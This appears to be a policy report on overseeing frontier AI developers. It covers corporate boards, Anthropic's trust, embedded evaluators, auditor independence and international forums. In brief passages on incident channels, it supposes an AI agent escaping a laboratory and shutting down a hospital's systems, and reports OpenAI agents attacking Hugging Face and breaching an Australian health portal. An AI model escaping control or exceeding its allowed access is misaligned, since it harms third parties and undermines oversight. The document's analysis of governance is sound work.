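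The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the threat even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman soon returned, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. A board of nine might have been harder to replace, or might never have agreed to act, but the staff could still have walked out.

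The directors also had trouble finding out what was happening. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required it. On either account, the directors dismissed a chief executive whose reports they did not trust.

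OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he helped judge his own company's releases. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote the committee's role into the agreements that allowed the change. Kolter sat on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, but attended the company's own board meetings only as an observer. The committee's other three members sat on both boards, so they could easily learn about the company's plans but also shared responsibility for its commercial results.

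In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. This secrecy makes the committee less useful to OpenAI's competitors. If OpenAI releases a model on schedule, Google cannot tell whether the committee found nothing wrong, demanded changes and got them, or barely reviewed the model. The committee could publish its decisions and leave out the technical details, which would give rivals some evidence without revealing secrets.

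### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets people outside the company choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of share, which was designed to let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, that number was four out of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

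The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to act through the directors they elect and can remove (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They also have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they objected to a release, their strongest response would be to replace directors and hope the new ones intervened in time.

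The Trust has also seldom had the board majority that it has the right to elect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors as of 7 October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the one elected by investors with preferred shares. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Vas Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so between then and October the Trust's directors outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most.

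The Trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that two founding trustees finished their terms in January 2026, leaving three members, including the newly appointed Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in July, but Cuéllar then left to run Anthropic's global affairs, which brought the Trust back to three. In October, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could at times have chosen most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies.

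Cuéllar's move shows how hard independence is to define. Trustees own no stake in Anthropic, but the prospect of a senior job there is also a financial interest. Anthropic says he stepped down from the Trust to join the company, and nothing suggests that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. A competitor might still wonder whether other trustees hoped for a similar offer. Requiring trustees to wait two years before working for Anthropic would remove much of the doubt, though it might deter good candidates.

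Anthropic's people keep a good deal of influence over the Trust. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to CIOL. The seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. Employees decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 by threatening to leave, and at Anthropic they would have a formal role in a similar dispute. This could protect the company from trustees' mistakes, but it also means that founders and employees could override the body that oversees them.

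The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to do that job.

The Trust has not yet faced a public test as severe as that of November 2023. It may have faced a less visible one in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to consult the Trust before approving changes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed with the new policy or objected and found that consultation gave them little power.

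A lack of technical expertise could also limit what the Trust does. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. In October its four members had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. People with these backgrounds may be well suited to judging a chief executive's candour, but they would probably need their own technical staff to dispute a claim that a model was safe.

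### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could provide some of that expertise. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outside testers have usually examined a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks before release. An embedded evaluator could also examine models in training and models that only employees use, if the company allows it.

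METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, which most earlier testers had not been offered. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR may have published everything it wanted to, but readers had to take that partly on trust. An embedded evaluator would be more convincing if it had the right to publish its conclusions with only trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

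Evaluators cannot stop a release unless somebody gives them that power or acts on what they find. They could report to an independent board, which would help with a problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023. They could also report to a regulator, or to the other developers in a joint agreement. If they reported only to management, they would help the company catch its own mistakes, but its rivals would learn nothing.

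Anthropic's statements about the pace of development show why outside confirmation would be useful. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. The promise leaves Anthropic to judge when it is confident enough. A competitor considering its own delay would want to know whether someone outside the company shared that confidence.

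If Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators, each would have to trust the other's choice. A single organisation working in both companies could apply the same tests and compare the results. But a leak or a biased judgement would do more damage, because that organisation would know both companies' secrets and evaluate them both.

### Knowledge, independence and capture

Insiders hear about failed tests, understand which results are surprising, and can tell when a reassuring summary leaves something out. Outsiders have less to lose by disagreeing, so the public has more reason to trust their approval. INPO's inspection teams combined both advantages by including staff from other utilities. AI developers would find this difficult because an engineer from a competitor would see the trade secrets that the company most wants to protect.

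A larger board can be harder to capture, but only if most of its members are independent. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of siding with the company whatever the evidence, and members decide independently. The chance that a majority sides with the company is 2.8 per cent on a board of three, 0.9 per cent on a board of five and 0.09 per cent on a board of nine. If the company helps to pick the members and each member's chance is instead 60 per cent, the figures become 65, 68 and 73 per cent, so adding members makes capture slightly more likely.

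Small boards with an even number of members deadlock easily. If members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, a committee of two ties half the time and a committee of four ties 37.5 per cent of the time. A tie leaves the default in place, so it stops a release that needs the committee's approval but allows one that the committee would have to vote to delay. A safety committee that must stay small for secrecy could therefore gain more from changing the default than from adding a member.

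Fixed terms would make it harder to replace overseers after an unpopular decision. Anthropic plans a similar arrangement for its board once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, so a group that won every contest would still need two elections to replace a majority. This would slow a hostile investor, but it would not have protected OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they faced losing nearly all their staff.

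### Independence by law

A legislature can bar a company from cancelling an outside review, a guarantee the company cannot credibly give on its own. Under the annual audits that Illinois plans, a developer that disliked its auditor's findings would still need an audit the following year, whereas a signatory of the voluntary White House accord could stop hiring an auditor.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a registry in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. A registry lets customers and rival developers check who is doing the work and gives the auditor a reputation to lose, though it does not show that the auditor is competent.

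Neither measure determines who picks and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. In the year before the collapse, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The law required these audits, but they failed to protect investors.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission yearly pollution audits. They normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory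 as compliant, and the factories in that group cut their pollution. The experiment shows that the same kind of auditor can behave very differently under different terms of employment, but it cannot isolate the effect of assigning auditors because the researchers changed several things at once.

A state could copy Gujarat's approach for AI by charging developers a fee, choosing their auditors and repeating a sample of the tests. The AI audit market would be smaller than Gujarat's. If there were only five developers and one firm audited them all, losing one client would take away a fifth of its work, so the firm would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with each of them. Central assignment would remove most of that pressure, but the state would still need enough technical staff to recognise a bad audit. Embedded evaluators could cover the months between yearly audits, and a law could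 stop developers from sending them away.

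## Clubs of states and universal forums on AI

A legislature can require audits of developers in its jurisdiction, but a developer abroad that sells nothing there can ignore them. Governments have therefore set up several bodies to agree on AI norms. They range from a dialogue between the United States and China to a United Nations forum open to all 193 member states. The table shows the main ones as of early December 2026.

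| Body | Members | United States and China | Decision rule | What members must do | Verification | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | 7 states and the EU; more than 50 countries in a wider support group | US only | Consensus | Promote a voluntary code for developers | Developers' own reports, published by the OECD | Common reporting format; effect on safety unknown |
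| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | 10 founders, including the EU | US only | Voluntary participation | Nothing binding; share testing methods | Joint tests of models | More similar testing methods; effect on developers unknown |
| Summit series (from 2023) | 28 states and the EU signed at Bletchley; 58 countries in Paris | Both signed at Bletchley; only China in Paris | Each state chooses whether to sign | Nothing binding | None | Several companies published safety frameworks before a summit deadline |
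| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 57 states and the EU negotiated it; each decides whether to join | US signed in 2024; China took no part | All parties must accept amendments | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; binding on states that ratify | States report to one another | Too early to judge |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; 193 states in the Dialogue | Both are UN members; US voted against the panel's line-up | General Assembly can vote but cannot bind states | Nothing binding | None | None known |
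| US–China dialogue (2026) | 2 states | Both | Both must agree | Hold talks and set up an incident channel | None announced | None known |
| Paris appeal (2026) | 6 states, with companies and civil-society groups | Neither government | Voluntary signature | Support independent tests and share warnings | Public directory of results planned | None known |
| British G20 plan (for 2027) | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Consensus | Undecided | Undecided | No agreement yet |

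### Breadth and depth so far

The duties in the table do not get lighter as membership grows, as they would if smaller bodies reached deeper agreements. The smallest body, the US–China dialogue, has some of the lightest duties, and the only legally binding text came from a negotiation among 57 states.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights would do little to support a norm of testing new models. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. Each state also chooses how to apply it to private companies. A state could probably ratify the convention without requiring any developer to test a new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three from Council of Europe members.

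None of the bodies in the table has produced a deep agreement so far, even those with few members. The table therefore cannot show whether a deep agreement would become shallower if more states joined.

One example is the G7, whose seven members are wealthy democracies and mostly close allies. In May 2026, after months of negotiation, their digital ministers made progress on protecting children online but did little more than acknowledge AI's energy use, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The ministers also agreed on priorities for secure AI, openness and the resilience of the digital sector (Digital Watch, *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*), but nothing they agreed requires developers to test their models.

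The AI summits appear to support the case for small groups. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 states and the EU agreed that developers should make AI safe. They also promised policies including transparency and testing, as The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* reports. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused. The Paris group was about twice as large but lacked the United States, which had joined the Bletchley agreement and has the most frontier developers.

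The larger number of signatories probably did not cause the American and British refusals to sign in Paris. The agenda had shifted from catastrophic risk to inclusion and sustainability, and the British government complained that the text did not address national security enough. The American government had also changed, and Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Both countries had accepted the Bletchley text alongside China, so they might also have refused to sign at a smaller Paris meeting with the same agenda.

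The clearest change in conduct came between those two summits. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before or around the deadline, and xAI published a draft. The timing suggests that the promise mattered, at least for companies that had not yet acted. It had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. But publishing a framework is a modest duty, and a company can later weaken the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge.

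### Technical work, secrets and speed

Governments have good reason to do some work in small groups, partly because testing AI models requires scarce experts who can agree on method. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded the network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* shows that some were already working together in pairs. In December 2025 the members renamed the network, dropping "safety" from its title, but continued their work on evaluation.

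American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint exercise, in which several institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1. Their results sometimes differed because of small choices in how they ran the tests. Two governments might therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because they used different test settings, so they need a common method before they can set a common standard. A handful of laboratories can develop such a method faster than 193 delegations could. Other states can then use it with little extra work, so this is a stronger argument for a small team of testers than for keeping the results inside a club.

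The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit membership. A detailed test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon could help someone to make one. Suppose each government that receives the details has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 2 per cent with two governments, 10 per cent with ten and 86 per cent with 193. A small group of states could keep the details and share only the conclusions, but the other states would have to trust those conclusions.

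A small club of governments that trust one another can still depend on companies for access to the most important models, and even a close ally may not get it. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* refers to reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The network's members avoided this problem in their first exercise because Llama 3.1 was an open model that they could run without Meta's permission.

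Small groups have also been faster. The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for AI developers that October. UN members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024 but did not appoint its experts until February 2026, by which time AI companies had released several more generations of models. The G7 achieved less than its speed suggests, because its code is voluntary and the OECD, which collects companies' reports on it, does not verify them. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate a treaty, but states that ratify it are legally bound by it.

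Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, has raised the related concern that consensus at the UN produces the lowest common denominator, which is Underdal's law applied to 193 states. But the General Assembly can also decide by vote, as it did when it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote prevented the United States from blocking the panel but could not make the US government listen to the panel's advice. If a norm on testing frontier models passed by the same vote, it would lack the support of the country where most leading developers are based.

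### States outside the clubs

The main objection to clubs is that their members make rules for people who have no say in them. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN secretary-general recorded which states took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley Declaration and a G7 ministerial statement. Seven states took part in all of them, and 118 states, or 61 per cent of the UN's membership, took part in none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South.

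One of the initiatives belonged to the G7, so at most seven states could have taken part in all of them, which makes the figure of seven less striking. The 118 states that took part in none are better evidence, because any state could have joined at least one initiative that was open to outsiders. Taking part means only that a government endorsed or helped to draft a text, so even the remaining 75 states may have done little to carry it out.

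Legitimacy affects compliance with a safety norm. A government that had no part in writing a standard has less reason to enforce it and may adopt it formally without complying, as some East Asian governments did with financial standards. Governments left out now may also become more important later. A state with no frontier developer today could host a large data centre in five years, or its citizens could modify a powerful open model. If it has already accepted a testing norm, other states will not have to persuade it once it has a profitable industry to protect.

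States excluded from one club can also join another. According to Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These partnerships may not involve safety rules, but a Western club that ignores such countries gives them little reason to prefer its standards to Chinese ones.

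China presents itself as a supporter of the universal approach. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. This position suits China, which is outside the G7 and the network of institutes but has a vote at the UN. President Trump, by contrast, said in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.)

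The UN's new bodies make few demands that either government would have to refuse. The scientific panel's members serve as individuals, no more than two may come from any one country, and they assess evidence without recommending policy. The Global Dialogue lets governments discuss that evidence, and is scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. A state cannot cheat on a discussion, so having 193 members does not create the trust problems it would in an arms agreement. A shared account of the evidence could also help with harder bargaining elsewhere, because cautious and relaxed governments would have less room to disagree about the size of the danger.

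Governments may also agree more than their separate rules suggest. The Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge studied 327 documents on AI governance and found that differing regional rules share common functions. If two regions both require a risk assessment, for example, they might accept each other's assessments without adopting the same law. A wide forum could work out which assessments count as equivalent. But documents with the same function can differ greatly in depth, because a risk assessment might be a two-page form or a month of adversarial testing. The study is therefore better evidence that many states could understand one another's rules than that they would comply with a demanding one.

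### A two-party channel

Composition matters more than size when comparing a club of allies with a dialogue between rivals. The real shares are unknown, but suppose American developers create 55 per cent of the danger from frontier AI, Chinese developers 35 per cent, and developers in states allied with America 10 per cent. If each member of a club of allies is 90 per cent likely to comply with a testing norm, the norm covers 58.5 per cent of the danger on average. An agreement between the United States and China, which together account for 90 per cent of the danger, would cover as much if each were only 65 per cent likely to comply.

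The example favours the club by assuming that its members would comply just as readily even with Chinese competitors outside it, although American developers often cite competition with China as a reason to continue development. On the other hand, it assumes that the United States and China could agree on the same norm, and so far they have agreed on much less.

The dialogue dates from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

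China's commerce ministry says that the AI dialogue between China and the US is part of the two countries' trade consultations, under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the ministry also said the two countries had already held a first session and would hold another by the end of November. The link to trade gives the dialogue two senior leaders who meet often. It may also expose the dialogue to disputes over other issues, since the two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

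In November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would be their first direct link on AI safety norms, though exchanging practices commits neither side to using them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Public accounts do not make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

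#### When a rival would send a warning

A government has a selfish reason to report some incidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. China might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate, so the United States would gain by explaining quickly what had happened. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't have to trust each other's good intentions to accept similar reasoning in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could lead to war.

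The same reasoning does not apply to an accident that stays inside one laboratory. Reporting it would reveal some of the laboratory's capabilities and weaknesses, while silence would carry little risk of retaliation. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents that have already crossed a border, even though reports of contained accidents could be very useful to the other country's developers, who may be about to make the same mistake.

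The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected a narrow arrangement of this kind. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm.

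Triolo's first condition is hard to meet. The United States has no general federal duty of this kind, and California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours to report an imminent danger to life. A developer may also not know what its own systems have done. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government could not have warned China during that week because it would not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible either.

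A channel also fails if one side does not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A two-party channel also leaves out third countries that an accident might harm. VOA reports that Australia, which is not a party to the dialogue, found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

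Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each would hesitate to slow down first. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said soon afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The two countries can share warnings despite this rivalry, but a joint limit on training would conflict with it.

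#### An unwritten promise about weapons

Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that the promise is not in any written statement from the talks. In 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

The new promise is broader, but nobody has settled its meaning. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations. A drone that selected and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Outsiders would also find either version almost impossible to verify, since missile damage looks the same whether an officer or a computer program chose the target. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in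 the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, also interviewed by VOA, warned that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure unless the two countries set clear limits.

### The Paris appeal

The participants in the Paris Call for AI safety and security trust one another more than the United States and China do, but they have less control over the danger. The call came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) names six signatory states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did Bessent, but their countries did not sign.

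Reports differ on how many companies took part. Libnanews (2026) reports seven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, names ten, along with four civil-society organisations. The text remains open to new signatories, so a few late signatures could explain the difference.

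The signatories support independent evaluation of advanced models, including tests for misuse and loss of control. They plan to create a common format for publishing non-sensitive results and to improve early warning of serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable or penalties.

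Most of the appeal's coverage comes from the companies that signed it. Of the six states, France is home to Mistral and Canada to Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic signed for themselves, but they are based in the United States, which did not sign and so has no commitment of its own to enforce. Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese developer is on the Canadian list. A body that lets both companies and states join can therefore reach important developers whose governments are reluctant, provided the developers themselves are willing.

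The appeal may require little more of OpenAI and Anthropic than California's law and their promise to admit embedded evaluators already do. The public directory could be more valuable, because comparable results would make a missing test obvious. But the directory has no deadline, unlike the frameworks that companies rushed to publish before the 2025 Paris summit. A sensible first step would be for signatories to set a date by which each must enter its newest model.

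The appeal also offers some evidence of a trade-off between breadth and depth when compared with an earlier statement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement from around the start of October in which 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. That statement was only a call to action, while the appeal, which six states signed about a month later, contained specific commitments. Canada, Norway and Finland supported both, but Australia supported the statement and is not listed as a signatory of the appeal.

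The trade-off predicts this pattern, but several other things differed. France organised the second text, states could still join it later, and some governments may have preferred to act alone. Australia announced its own mandatory evaluations the same month, which would be deeper than anything in the appeal. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A country can stay out of a common text because it wants deeper commitments, shallower ones or a different approach.

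### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain was absent from the October statement and did not sign in Paris, but it hopes to lead the next attempt. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) quotes its prime minister, Andy Burnham, telling the UN in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". The G20's members are 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. They include both the United States and China.

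The National reports that the government also speaks of a "coalition of the willing", which could be a very different body. The G20 decides by consensus, so a pact among all its members could go no further than Washington and Beijing would allow. A coalition could adopt stricter rules without them but would cover few of the leading developers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a news report based on an analysis by Politico, says that Burnham's pact would need the approval of both powers. It also predicts that he will avoid any substantial move at the December 2026 summit in Miami and begin private talks on a wider agreement, to be reached in Manchester in November 2027.

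Britain may be cautious because it is trying to keep the United States in the talks. Signing every statement on controlling frontier models would make it harder for Britain to act as a broker with an administration that rejects international regulation. But a coalition needs members that will act before the most reluctant ones agree, and Britain has twice let others act first.

Burnham has compared his plan with Britain's response to the financial crisis, when Gordon Brown chaired the 2009 G20 summit in London and governments pledged more than $1 trillion to stabilise the world economy. Those governments were already suffering from the crisis and were spending money to rescue economies including their own. An AI agreement would ask some of them to hold back a profitable industry before a disaster. The recent incidents may have narrowed this difference, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest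 they have not removed it.

A coalition would have more influence if its members allowed only tested models into their markets. Britain is the world's third-largest AI market, according to The Business Times, and could withhold access that American developers want. If Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU all required the same independent evaluation, a developer could undergo it once and sell in all of them, whether or not its own government had joined. Gilligan's argument suggests that members would not all need the same duties. States that host frontier developers could inspect them, while the others could keep untested models off their markets and report incidents.

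Developers could respond by keeping their most capable models out of those markets, and Washington could threaten tariffs. A sales rule would also not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. The coalition would therefore still need the United States and China to cooperate on the most dangerous work, which is a reason to pursue the G20 pact as well.

Britain has not yet imposed such duties at home. In October it was still considering whether to pass a law requiring reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House. Passing that law before the Manchester summit would give other members a working rule to copy. It would also give Britain's institute information that companies now provide only voluntarily.
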